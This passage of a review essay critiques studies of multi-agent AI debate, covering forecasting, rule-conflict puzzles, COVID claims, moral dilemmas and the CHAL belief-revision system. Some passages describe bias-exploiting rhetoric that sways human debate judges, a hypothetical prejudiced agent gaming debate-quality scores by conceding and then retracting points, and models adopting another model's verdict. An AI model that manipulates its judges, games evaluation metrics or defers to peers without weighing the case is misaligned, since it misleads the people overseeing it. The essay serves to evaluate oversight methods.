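Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and named the culprit. Rewriting one side's speeches to exploit common biases, without changing the facts of the story, moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used the rewritten speeches. The study used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so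 ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

In the same study, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four mystery stories and that side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to solve.

Detective stories have solutions, so the researchers could see when rhetoric had misled someone. On a moral question, a reader may prefer one side because its argument is better or because it fits what they already believe. Pitre and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion, but could not check that they did. A better design would recruit people from both sides of the dispute and ask them to identify specific objections that the debate had answered or overlooked. If supporters and opponents of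 genetic modification both think a new safety objection is relevant, their agreement is hard to explain by a shared bias toward one answer.

### Practice questions that do have answers

Researchers can also test the same debate procedure on questions that require similar reasoning but eventually get an answer, such as forecasting questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. If an agent gives an event a probability of 0.8, its squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One bad result does not refute a forecast of 80%, so researchers need many questions.

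Forecasts can also show whether coherence tests measure anything useful. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) asks forecasters for logically related probabilities. For example, an agent that gives A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.4 if A happens, should give 0.2 to both happening. Some of these checks correlated strongly with Brier scores, so coherence can be a guide to accuracy before the outcome is known.

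He and colleagues found a similar link for the Martingale Score. Among models that reasoned step by step, those with scores near zero forecast slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, and those with scores around 0.04 forecast worse. They did not establish such a link in paper review, where the answer key was a committee's decision. That key is unreliable because committees often disagree.

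Success on the practice questions may not carry over to other tasks. With the same models and prompts, debate showed significant entrenchment in none of the 18 forecasting tests but in 11 of the 18 paper-review tests.

Puzzles with fixed rules, such as the knights and knaves puzzles used by Wu and colleagues, are even further from contested questions. They test whether an agent can follow an argument to its conclusion and abandon a contradiction. But the rules determine which statements count against which, while in a dispute between individual freedom and the interests of future people, much of the disagreement is about which claims count against which.

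### A debate can pass every test and still be wrong

In a variant of the genetic modification example, the five agents are copies of one model, and none of them knows that the safety study has been withdrawn. On this and similar questions, objections lower their beliefs about as often as replies raise them, so the revisions are unpredictable and the Martingale Score is close to zero. Their probabilities for "yes" and "no" also add up to 100%, so they pass the check that Prasad and Nguyen applied to opposing bets.

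A debate can look sound even when its main premise is false. The agents may reach the same conclusion when the speaking order or wording changes and when they swap sides, and another model trained on similar data may agree. They may also answer one another's points, share influence evenly and come to agree gradually. Human readers who have not heard about the withdrawal may find the discussion excellent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) points out that when copies of one model check claims against a shared set of sources, discussion cannot reveal a source that none of them received.

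A prejudiced agent can score equally well. Suppose an agent gives 0.9 to the view that tradition should outweigh individual choice, and returns to 0.9 after every debate. Its final belief always matches its first, so the Martingale Score detects nothing, and no change of setup alters its conclusion. If its belief never moved during a debate, its engagement score would be zero, which would reveal the prejudice. But if it concedes a point in one round and retracts it in the next, with good reasons each time, it also gets a respectable engagement score.

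### Which tests together would justify calling a debate an improvement?

A debate should first be compared with the same agents reconsidering the question alone, using the same amount of computation, because Hao and colleagues found that about half of the changes from right to wrong answers happened without any peers. The debate should then do better than this baseline on the practice questions with known answers that are most similar to the contested question. Otherwise there is little reason to expect debate to help when nobody can check the answer.

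On the contested question itself, belief revisions should not be predictable from the opening beliefs, and the final conclusion should stay the same when the order, wording, assigned sides or adjudicator change. At least one adjudicator should be from a different model family or be a person who initially held the opposite view. A debate that fails either test is flawed, even if its process scores are high.

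Judging debate by stability alone would favor the most stubborn agents, so agents should also be judged on their sensitivity to good reasons. Researchers can test this sensitivity by introducing a defeater, such as telling the agents that the safety study has been withdrawn. In a second run, they could give the agents an irrelevant note of the same length. Arguments that depend on the study should weaken in the first run and stay the same in the second. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* uses a small version of this comparison. After an exchange of objections, agents endorsed their earlier statements less when they read a peer's argument than when they read neutral filler.

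Finally, the transcript should contain an identifiable gain, such as a new objection, a withdrawn bad argument or a condition that the opening answers lacked. Readers with opposing views should be able to recognize the gain as relevant without knowing whether the text came from the debate or from agents working alone. If a debate met all these requirements, there would be good reason to think it had improved the agents' reasoning, even if the readers still disagreed about the answer.

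## What has debate achieved on defeasible and contested questions?

Experiments on defeasible and contested questions meet few of these requirements. Debate has sometimes helped human judges or forecasting models get closer to the right answer when there is one. On questions without a right answer, the studies mostly show that agents come to agree or change their opinions, which could be for the better or the worse.

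### Puzzles with conflicting rules

*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains puzzles whose rules contradict one another, with a list of priorities that determines which rule takes precedence. The solver must decide whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown. A program generates the puzzles, so each has an answer key.

One of them asks whether a liger suspects a goat. Leaving out some details that make no difference, it goes as follows.

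- The beetle has captured the badger's king and torn down the fish's castle. By Rule 1, an animal that has done both wants to see the bear.
- By Rule 6, if any animal wants to see the bear, the liger suspects the goat.
- The pelican has invented a time machine. By Rule 2, it therefore swears to the liger.
- By Rule 3, if the pelican swears to the liger and the songbird does not hug the liger, the liger does not suspect the goat. Rule 3 has priority over Rule 6.
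- By Rule 5, if any animal suspects the dalmatian, the pelican does not swear to the liger. Rule 5 has priority over Rule 2.

Rules 1 and 6 lead to the conclusion that the liger suspects the goat. Rule 3 would override them, but it applies only if the songbird does not hug the liger. No fact in the puzzle establishes that, so the statement is proved. If the puzzle added that the songbird does not hug the liger, Rule 3 would apply and the answer would change to disproved. If it also added that some animal suspects the dalmatian, Rule 5 would cancel the pelican's oath, so Rule 3 would no longer apply and the answer would change back to proved.

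The models that Kazemi and colleagues tested are long out of date. They did worse on puzzles with more conflicts, and they often gave invalid proofs for correct answers. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reused the puzzles to test newer models and found that they answered "unknown" too often because they missed proofs that existed.

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a four-week project by one researcher, ran judged debates on 120 of these puzzles. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, or two of the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defended different answers for three rounds. In the main experiment, one of the two answers was always right. Each debate ran twice, with the positions swapped. The table shows how often five judges were right, in percent.

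| Judge | Without debate | After Haiku debates | After Sonnet debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8 | 59.2 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.5 | 63.7 | 79.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2 | 55.8 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.8 | 47.1 | 50.8 |

DeepSeek judged only 81 of the 240 Sonnet debates, and on those puzzles it scored 64.2% without debate.

The gains look larger than they are because the judges chose among three answers without a debate, but apparently chose between only the two that the debaters had defended after one. If half of Haiku's wrong answers had been the option that the debate left out, and Haiku had guessed between the other two in those cases, its accuracy would have risen from 45.8% to about 59% without any arguments. That is as high as it scored after the Haiku debates, though lower than its 67.5% after the Sonnet debates. The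 same problem makes the losses worse, since Sonnet and Gemini did less well on what should have been an easier task, with Gemini close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In a separate test, neither debater defended the right answer, and every judge scored 0%. If the judges had to side with one of the debaters, 0% was the only possible score, though the project presents the result as a catastrophic failure of debate.

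Some of Sonnet's errors fit the tendency to answer "unknown" too often. Whenever the right answer was "disproved", the opposing debater argued for "unknown". In the debates between copies of Sonnet, Sonnet judged wrongly and Haiku judged rightly in 37 cases. In 22 of these, Sonnet chose "unknown" when the right answer was "disproved".

Haiku was also right and Sonnet wrong on the liger puzzle. Sonnet assumed that the conditions of Rule 3 were met and based its verdict on that rule's priority. Haiku sided with the correct debater, but its explanation didn't mention that nothing in the puzzle established what the songbird had done. Debate may have improved some judges' accuracy on these puzzles, but a right verdict did not always mean that the judge had found the right reason.

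### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Factual claims can be controversial even when experts have checked them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The 121 claims, such as that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

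The participants gave an initial answer, talked to AI advisers for three rounds and answered again. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. In both conditions, the advisers cited scientific sources and participants could question them. Each condition had 448 sessions. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent.

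| Participants | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The 15.2-point improvement reported in the abstract for people with mainstream views is the gap between their final accuracy after a debate and after talking to a single adviser. About half of that gap arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. The corresponding gap for skeptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

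Debate also helped the mainstream group because participants corrected about 43% of their wrong opening answers and abandoned only about 13% of their right ones. Since 64% of their opening answers were right, the correction rate had to be at least 1.8 times the abandonment rate for debate not to lower their accuracy, and it was more than three times as high. With a single adviser, they abandoned about 36% of their right answers.

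Strongly held errors were harder to correct. Participants who were less than 40% confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates, compared with 33.3% for those who were at least 70% confident. The single adviser corrected slightly more of these confident errors (41.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. Debate had a clearer advantage in protecting right answers. Confident participants abandoned them in 13.1% of debates, compared with 26.7% of sessions with one adviser.

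Participants remained overconfident. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate, much better than the 0.335 after one-sided advice from a single adviser. But it was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50% confidence.

The experiment had no condition where people read the evidence for both sides without debaters, so the gain might come from seeing balanced evidence rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. If so, a well-organized list of considerations might help as much as a debate on contested questions, and it would be easier to produce.

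Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o and the debaters both had profiles of the participants, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debate, more often than the participants themselves. But with or without profiles, its verdicts matched the human judges' in only about two-thirds of debates. An AI judge can apparently be more accurate than a group of people and still predict their conclusions poorly.

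### Forecasts

A forecast is defeasible when a model makes it, and the outcome later settles whether it was right. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, covering subjects such as geopolitics, economics and technology. Groups of three models made independent forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this is one of the few tests of discussion among models that were leading at the time.

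The researchers measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.22 and a forecast of 20% has a loss of 1.61. The table shows the average loss of the group forecasts.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same background information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
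| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, while copies of one model did not improve. The improvement, a fall from 0.501 to 0.481, is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It was the only statistically significant change among the four comparisons Schneider and Schramm made (p = 0.017). They did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and with a strict adjustment this result would narrowly miss significance.

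Still, this is a fairer test than many because the starting point was a combined forecast from three models, not a single model's answer. Discussion therefore seems to have added a little accuracy beyond combining forecasts. Some of the gain may come from giving the models a second attempt, but this is less likely because the copies also had one and did not benefit. Models that reconsidered alone would have been a better comparison.

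The experiment was also meant to test whether agents can pool what they know. In two conditions, each agent received different background information, taken from comments on the tournament's website. But this information did not make forecasts significantly more accurate even before any discussion, so the agents had little useful information to pool.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) extends this idea by deliberately giving each agent different evidence. The agents can then share new information, so their expected accuracy need not stay flat, as it does in the counting model.

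### Moral dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested debate on moral dilemmas that had no right answer to score against. They took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that had divided readers most. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each post for up to four rounds. Each model could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

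GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict when both models answered at the same time, but the models debating it often changed theirs. Claude changed its opening verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, and Gemini in 41.2%. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, each changed its verdict in about a third of the dilemmas.

GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66.1% of the dilemmas and after discussion on another 24.5%. Since GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of all the dilemmas, at least 87% of these later agreements must have been on its opening verdict. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three models, siding with the writer in about 80% of its opening verdicts, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. A user who saw only the final agreement might think both models had reached it by weighing the case, when Claude had usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdict.

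Taking turns changed which model deferred to the other. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they agreed only 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate this effect from each model's general preferences. If another agent had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it too were 9.2 times as high. For example, GPT-4.1 would choose a verdict about 70% of the time if it would otherwise have chosen it 20% of the time. The odds were 5.2 times as high for Gemini and almost unchanged for Claude.

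When all three models debated, they reached agreement on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict could depend on the speaking order. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the group sided with the writer more than 70% of the time. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

There is some evidence that the models also exchanged reasons. A separate model listed up to five values behind each response, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that stayed unresolved. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty after changing their verdicts, while GPT-4.1 most often took up empathy.

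The measure of value overlap cannot distinguish an agent that adopts a value because it found the argument convincing from one that adopts the verdict first and then repeats the justification that came with it. More overlap does not mean that the debate covered more reasons, since two agents can come to share values by dropping the ones they disagreed on. The clearest result of these debates was agreement. The models are also old, and each debate ran only once, so individual verdicts might differ if the debates were repeated.

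Discussion can also push a whole group in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which directly harming one person would benefit a larger number. All six found the harm more acceptable after discussing it in groups of two or three than when they reasoned alone. Groups of people shift the same way, but apparently because they become more sensitive to outcomes, whereas the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between the people affected.

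Whether this shift is an improvement depends on the moral theory. A utilitarian might welcome it, but someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person as a means would not. The shift is also suspicious because an observer could predict it, and a coherent reasoner's changes of mind should not be predictable.

The character an agent plays also affects how a debate turns out. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models argued about moral dilemmas while playing characters who differed in six respects. Two of these, political ideology and personality, were among the strongest predictors of what an agent decided and how persuasive it was. If a character's politics help predict who wins, researchers cannot treat a win as a sign of the better argument.

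### Questions on which people are divided

Policy questions also pose a problem because a debate usually ends with a verdict for one side, even when informed people remain split. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and policy disputes such as whether legal protection for immigrants who came to the United States as children is good for the country. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

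They put the questions to five models in different roles. A model could answer directly, judge two written answers, or take part in a debate in which two copies argued for opposite sides and a third gave the verdict. In every role, it could stay neutral or declare a tie. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but much more likely to take a side when they judged or debated. The judges also tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating.

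A judge who sides with one of two popular answers may have good reason to think it is better supported. But if debate had revealed such reasons, it should have changed the judges' minds more often. Here it seems to have made their verdicts more decisive without making them more responsive to argument. That is a loss for a person who wants to understand a policy dispute, because a verdict for one side doesn't show how closely people are divided.

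### Do agents change their minds as people do?

Some researchers use discussions between agents to predict how people would influence one another. They judge success by how closely the agents resemble real people, which they can measure even on questions without a right answer.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from discussions among 2,788 people in the United States. Each group of four discussed one of 107 controversial statements, such as that euthanasia can be justified. Participants first rated the statement privately from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree). They then had one conversation with each of the other three members, writing a short public post before each conversation, and privately rated the statement again at the end.

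For each participant, the researchers created an agent with the same demographic profile, opening opinion and first post. In the main test, four of these agents continued the discussion by themselves, so each group of agents can be compared with the people it represents. For example, if four people's opinion ratings started at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and ended at 2, 2, 5 and 5, but their agents all ended at 4, the agents would have reached an agreement that the people did not.

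Without special training, groups of agents converged much more than groups of people. Chuang and colleagues also found that the agents were too sensitive to their peers' opinions. Training three small models on the human conversations reduced the excess agreement, including on topics left out of the training, but the agents still did not change their opinions quite as people do.

People are not an ideal standard for good reasoning, since they may cling to a view despite a strong objection. The agents' extra agreement could in principle mean that the agents were more open to reason. But it is not evidence that people with the same views would have agreed, so a consensus among agents playing opposing groups should not count as a compromise that those groups would accept. The benchmark can help make simulations more realistic, but it does not measure whether anyone's opinion improved.

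### Preferences and open-ended writing

Choi and colleagues tested debate and voting on pairs of chatbot replies, with an answer key that records people's preferences. This task falls between factual questions and questions of taste. With Qwen2.5-7B, neither method recovered people's preferences. The nine debate set-ups scored between 46.7% and 50.7%, and the vote scored 48.7%, while random guessing would score 50%.

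The other models did slightly better. With Llama3.1-8B, the vote scored 49.7%, and all six set-ups without a central agent scored between 52.3% and 54.0%. The best of them matched people's choices on 13 more pairs out of 300 than the vote did, which is too few to rule out chance. With GPT-4, the vote scored 56.1%, and debate fell from 55.8% after one round to 54.6% after three.

These scores are weak evidence of whether debate helps people or models think about preferences. Choi and colleagues asked the agents which reply was "relatively more helpful and/or harmless", without explaining how to weigh the two. Suppose one reply fully answers a risky question and the other refuses. The first may be more helpful and the second more harmless, so two agents could disagree about which is better without either being mistaken. A good debate might bring out this conflict, but the score would depend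 only on whether the choice matched the label.

Their small test on news summaries, in which word-overlap scores barely changed over three rounds, has a similar limitation. Each score came from the best agent in that round, and the researchers needed a reference summary to identify that agent. A user without a reference summary would not know which of the five summaries to choose.

The scores could also miss a real improvement. If an agent read its peers' summaries and added an important fact that the reference had left out, its score would not rise and might fall. To test whether debate widens coverage, researchers would have to list each article's important points and count how many the summaries included before and after the exchange. They could use the same method for contested questions by counting objections and conditions instead of facts.

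## Can structured belief revision make debate useful without ground truth?

Giovannelli and Kent start from three findings about questions with an answer key: voting explains most of debate's gains, exchanging answers leaves the expected belief unchanged, and debaters become more confident without good reason. They conclude that debate's real value lies in defeasible domains. In their system for such questions, each agent writes out its belief as a graph of claims and supports, then revises it after an adjudicator rules on every objection. In their experiments, the adjudicator's standards largely determined which side did better. They did not test whether the final beliefs were better than those from an ordinary debate or a single agent.

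### From answerable to contested questions

Debate's poor results on questions with an answer key are no evidence that it works well on contested questions. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think debate helps with them.

Debate may be useful on questions without ground truth because voting, its strongest rival on exam questions, is hard to apply to them. But a single agent can still list objections to its own view and revise it, with less computation. Debate may also be useful because people may want objections and hidden assumptions on a contested question more than they want a verdict, though a single agent might find the same objections.

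Some causes of debate's failures also apply to questions without ground truth, since agents that follow a majority or share a gap in their training do so whether or not the correct answer is known.

The earlier results do not count directly against Giovannelli and Kent's system either, because Choi and colleagues' counting model doesn't cover its procedure. In this system, a separate adjudicator decides which objections succeed, and agents revise their beliefs accordingly. Their beliefs can drift in a direction that depends on the adjudicator's rulings.

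Success is harder to define. Giovannelli and Kent use "truth" to mean the most defensible position that an agent can reach, and they doubt that defeasible domains have objectively correct positions. That doubt is too sweeping, since medical diagnoses and forecasts are defeasible and can still be correct. Their definition also makes failure hard to detect, because the system itself measures how defensible a position is.

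### How an agent revises a claim about free will

The system is called CHAL, short for Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language. Each agent reasons from an assigned philosophical standpoint. In the main experiments, an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. The Empiricist requires observation or experiment, while the Supernaturalist treats faith and reason as complementary sources of knowledge.

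An agent's belief consists of definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims and an overall thesis, along with the best known objections to its view and the questions it cannot answer. Every component except the objections and open questions has a strength from 0 to 1. Links record which components support which others.

The Empiricist's first claim was that evidence fails to support libertarian free will, the ability to make choices that earlier causes do not fully determine. It had four supports:

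| Support | Strength |
|---|---|
| Assumption: mental events depend on the brain | 0.90 |
| Assumption: libertarian free will requires evidence of undetermined causes | 0.70 |
| Evidence: a brain signal precedes the reported intention to move by about 300 milliseconds | 0.70 |
| Evidence: brain scans predict some choices up to 10 seconds before awareness | 0.75 |

No claim can be stronger than its weakest active support, so this one could not exceed 0.70. If an opponent got the second assumption lowered to 0.40, the claim would fall to 0.40 or below, even though the evidence had not changed.

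Each round then has four steps.

1. **Challenge.** Each agent challenges components of every opponent's belief. It can attack a premise, a conclusion or the step between them.
2. **Rebuttal.** The defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers.
3. **Ruling.** The adjudicator scores both sides from 0 to 1 for logic, ethics or a mixture. A side wins if it leads by at least 0.15. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.
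4. **Revision.** A defender who loses must weaken part of its belief, and one whose exchange is unresolved must record an open question. A successful defense adds 0.02 to the component's strength, up to a total of 0.15. Agents can then add material, withdraw weak claims and rewrite their thesis.

In one debate, the Empiricist's claim had fallen to 0.34 when the Supernaturalist challenged it again, asking how brain data that predicted choices only about 77% of the time could rule out every undetermined influence. The Empiricist deferred, admitting that it could not yet tell measurement noise from real indeterminism. The adjudicator treated this as a concession and ruled for the Supernaturalist by 0.8 to 0.2, and the Empiricist withdrew the claim.

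The objection was good, but it attacked a stronger statement than the Empiricist had made. The Empiricist claimed that evidence fails to support libertarian free will, which can be true even if the evidence does not rule it out. Neither the Empiricist nor the adjudicator pointed this out. A better revision might have kept this claim and dropped the further claim that the brain determines choices.

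The weakest-support rule makes sense when an argument needs all its supports, but it works badly when they are alternatives. If two independent studies, each with a strength of 0.8, support a claim, adding a third with a strength of 0.2 lowers the claim's limit from 0.8 to 0.2.

The rule also handles withdrawn evidence strangely, because it leaves out supports that an agent has retracted. Suppose the claim that a genetic technique is safe rests on a study with strength 0.8 and expert opinion with strength 0.7. If an opponent casts doubt on the study and its strength falls to 0.2, the claim can be no stronger than 0.2. If the agent retracts the study, the limit returns to 0.7. The agent may still decide to weaken the claim, but the rule doesn't require it.

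### What does the thesis score measure?

The thesis is the only component whose strength comes entirely from a formula. With the default settings and n active claims, it is

thesis strength = average claim strength × n/(n + 1).

Three claims at 0.6 each give a thesis strength of 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. Adding a weaker claim at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.575 but raises the multiplier to 4/5, so the thesis strength increases to 0.46.

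The formula is equivalent to adding up the claim strengths and dividing by n + 1, so a new claim raises the score whenever it is stronger than the current score, even if it is weaker than every existing claim. Withdrawing a claim that is weaker than the current score also raises the score.

Giovannelli and Kent describe the strengths as subjective probabilities, so a claim with strength 0.9 has about a 10% chance of being wrong. The thesis score cannot be a probability of this kind. The table compares it with two probabilities, assuming the claims are independent.

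| Measure | Three claims at 0.6 | With a fourth at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis strength | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Chance that all the claims are true | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Chance that at least one is true | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If the thesis requires all the claims, adding another can never make it more probable. If one true claim is enough, the thesis is far more probable than its score. For example, a thesis based on a single certain claim scores only 0.5. Stating one claim at 0.8 in four ways instead of once raises the thesis's score from 0.40 to 0.64. The formula does not correct for this repetition, though an opponent might object to it.

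The increase for a successful defense is not a probability update either. Surviving a strong objection is better evidence for a claim than surviving a weak one, yet both add 0.02. In one debate, these increases raised the Empiricist's definition of physicalism from 0.90 to 1.0, which means established beyond reasonable dispute on CHAL's scale. The agent still called the definition philosophically contested in its note.

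The thesis score is better understood as a measure of how broad a position is and how well it has fared under CHAL's rules. Agents are supposed to maximize it, and before each revision a program shows them how much several possible changes would raise it. For example, if an agent has three claims with a strength of 0.6, raising their average strength by 0.1 would add 0.075 to the score, while adding another claim at 0.6 would add 0.03. Agents cannot simply declare their existing claims stronger, so they have an incentive to add moderately strong claims and withdraw weak ones, whether or not that improves the argument.

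Giovannelli and Kent print one Empiricist agent's complete belief before and after a five-round debate. The agent began with three claims, with strengths of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, and a thesis strength of 0.50. By the end, it had withdrawn two of these claims. One relied on treating the failure to detect undetermined causes as evidence that there are none, and the other on inferring causation from correlation. The agent had also narrowed the third claim to exclude people with addictions or compulsive disorders, and added two new ones. The final three claims had strengths of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.50, and the thesis strength was 0.37.

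The objections were sound, so lower confidence was reasonable. In this case good judgment happened to match the incentive, because withdrawing the two claims also raised the score slightly. Those claims had fallen to 0.34 and 0.30, and keeping them would have given a thesis strength of 0.35.

### Changing the adjudicator's standards

The main experiment varied only the adjudicator's instructions, which were to judge by logic alone, by Kantian ethics alone, or by both with equal weight. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small and now outdated reasoning model, played both debaters and the adjudicator. Each condition had ten debates of five rounds, all starting from the same pair of beliefs.

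Giovannelli and Kent chose the winner by a separate performance score, which averages points for successful and failed challenges and defenses. The Empiricist's thesis started with a strength of 0.50 and the Supernaturalist's with 0.53.

| Standard | Empiricist scored highest | Supernaturalist scored highest | Final thesis strengths (Empiricist, Supernaturalist) | Unresolved exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
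| Logic | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.46, 0.35 | 7.8% |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.49, 0.37 | 11.8% |
| Ethics | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.52, 0.52 | 73.2% |

The wins under ethics add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie.

The reversal under ethics is less dramatic than it looks from the wins alone. The adjudicator resolved only about 13 of the roughly 50 exchanges in each debate. Based on the reported rates, the Supernaturalist won an average of 8.5 exchanges per debate and the Empiricist 4.9. The two theses ended equally strong.

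Most exchanges were unresolved because they concerned evidence or inference, which the ethical standard did not cover. Where the standard applied, it tended to favor free will, since Kantian ethics treats people as autonomous agents. In one exchange, the Empiricist argued from brain data that choices have earlier causes. The adjudicator gave this argument an ethics score of 0.1 because denying free will undermines autonomy, but that unwelcome consequence is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

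The same problem affected the mixed condition. The Supernaturalist objected that brain signals might predict choices without causing them. The Empiricist replied that stimulating the brain changes people's decisions. The adjudicator accepted that this answered the objection but still ruled for the Supernaturalist on ethical grounds.

The experiment therefore shows that the adjudicator's instructions can change who wins, though the direction of the change is unsurprising. An ethical standard would suit the question of whether to genetically modify future generations much better, but even there, choosing the standard could settle much of the dispute in advance.

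The adjudicator was not always consistent under a single standard. In two debates judged by ethics, the Empiricist attacked the assumption that moral responsibility implies free will. Both times it objected that legal systems or philosophical theories hold people responsible even if their choices have earlier causes, and the Supernaturalist's reply was nearly the same in both debates. The first ruling favored the Supernaturalist by 0.8 to 0.3, and the second favored the Empiricist by the same margin.

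Giovannelli and Kent attribute the contradiction to a tension within Kantian ethics. That is possible, but o4-mini may give different rulings on similar exchanges by chance. Submitting each exchange several times would have shown how much the rulings vary.

The fall in thesis strengths also has at least two possible explanations. Under logic, the adjudicator ruled for the challenger in 58.6% of exchanges, and each such ruling forced the defender to weaken its belief. The agents may have started overconfident, as Giovannelli and Kent suggest, but an adjudicator that accepted weak objections too readily would produce the same fall. A test with deliberately bad objections could help distinguish the two explanations.

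### Adding a third agent

Giovannelli and Kent also repeated the mixed condition with a third debater, a Phenomenologist, who treats first-person experience as a basic source of knowledge. They report that all the agents' final beliefs clustered more tightly than with two debaters. They interpret this as refinement, because the Phenomenologist challenged both the Empiricist's and the Supernaturalist's assumptions on different grounds.

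The clustering appears on a two-dimensional map of the beliefs' wording and strengths. Such maps distort distances, so measuring the spread in the original data would give stronger evidence. The thesis scores do not all show the same pattern. The margin of error for the Supernaturalist's final thesis strength grew from 0.03 with two agents to 0.08 with three, so its score varied more from debate to debate.

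The third agent also increased the number of exchanges from about 50 to 150. Each original debater took part in twice as many as before, so more criticism alone might have had the same effect as a new point of view. The experiment needed another condition in which either two agents exchanged twice as many challenges or the third agent shared a standpoint with one of the others.

The Empiricist had the highest performance score in nine of the ten three-agent debates, but its average thesis strength fell to 0.39, from 0.49 in the two-agent debates. The Phenomenologist won only one debate but ended with the strongest thesis, at 0.42. Ranking the agents by performance can therefore give a different result from ranking them by thesis strength, and CHAL has no independent measure of which agent did best.

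Using o4-mini for every agent may also limit how different their ideas are. The assigned standpoints did produce different opening beliefs, and most standpoints formed distinct groups when Giovannelli and Kent generated ten beliefs for each of the twelve. But agents that use different vocabulary can still overlook the same objection.

*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) provides some evidence that agents disagree more when they use different models. Its agents had different values to represent in policy discussions but tended to choose the same option. Giving each set of values to a different small model reduced the concentration of first choices on a child-welfare question from 70.9% to 46.1%. More disagreement is not always better, but this result suggests that instructions alone may not produce much of it.

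### Did the debates improve the beliefs?

The best evidence for CHAL is in its transcripts. In one debate, the Empiricist defined a statement about the physical world as meaningful only if observation or experiment could test it. The Supernaturalist asked how anyone could test that definition. This is a classic objection to a once influential philosophical doctrine, and the adjudicator upheld it.

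One debate on genetically modifying future generations also produced a serious objection. The first agent argued that it is permissible to prevent inherited disease this way, because there is a duty to prevent suffering. The second replied that if the intervention leads to a different person being born, it has not spared anyone an illness (the non-identity problem). The strength of the assumed duty fell from 0.90 to 0.60, and the first agent eventually withdrew its claim.

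CHAL produced a good objection, but the withdrawal went too far. If the intervention benefits nobody in particular, the duty to prevent suffering may not require it, but it does not follow that the intervention wrongs anyone or is impermissible.

A single agent might have found the same objections, since both are well known. Giovannelli and Kent did not compare CHAL with a single agent that criticized and revised its own belief graph, or with the same debaters exchanging ordinary text, so they cannot tell how much the other agents, the graph and the extra computation each contributed. They also did not ask people to judge whether the final beliefs were better than the opening ones.

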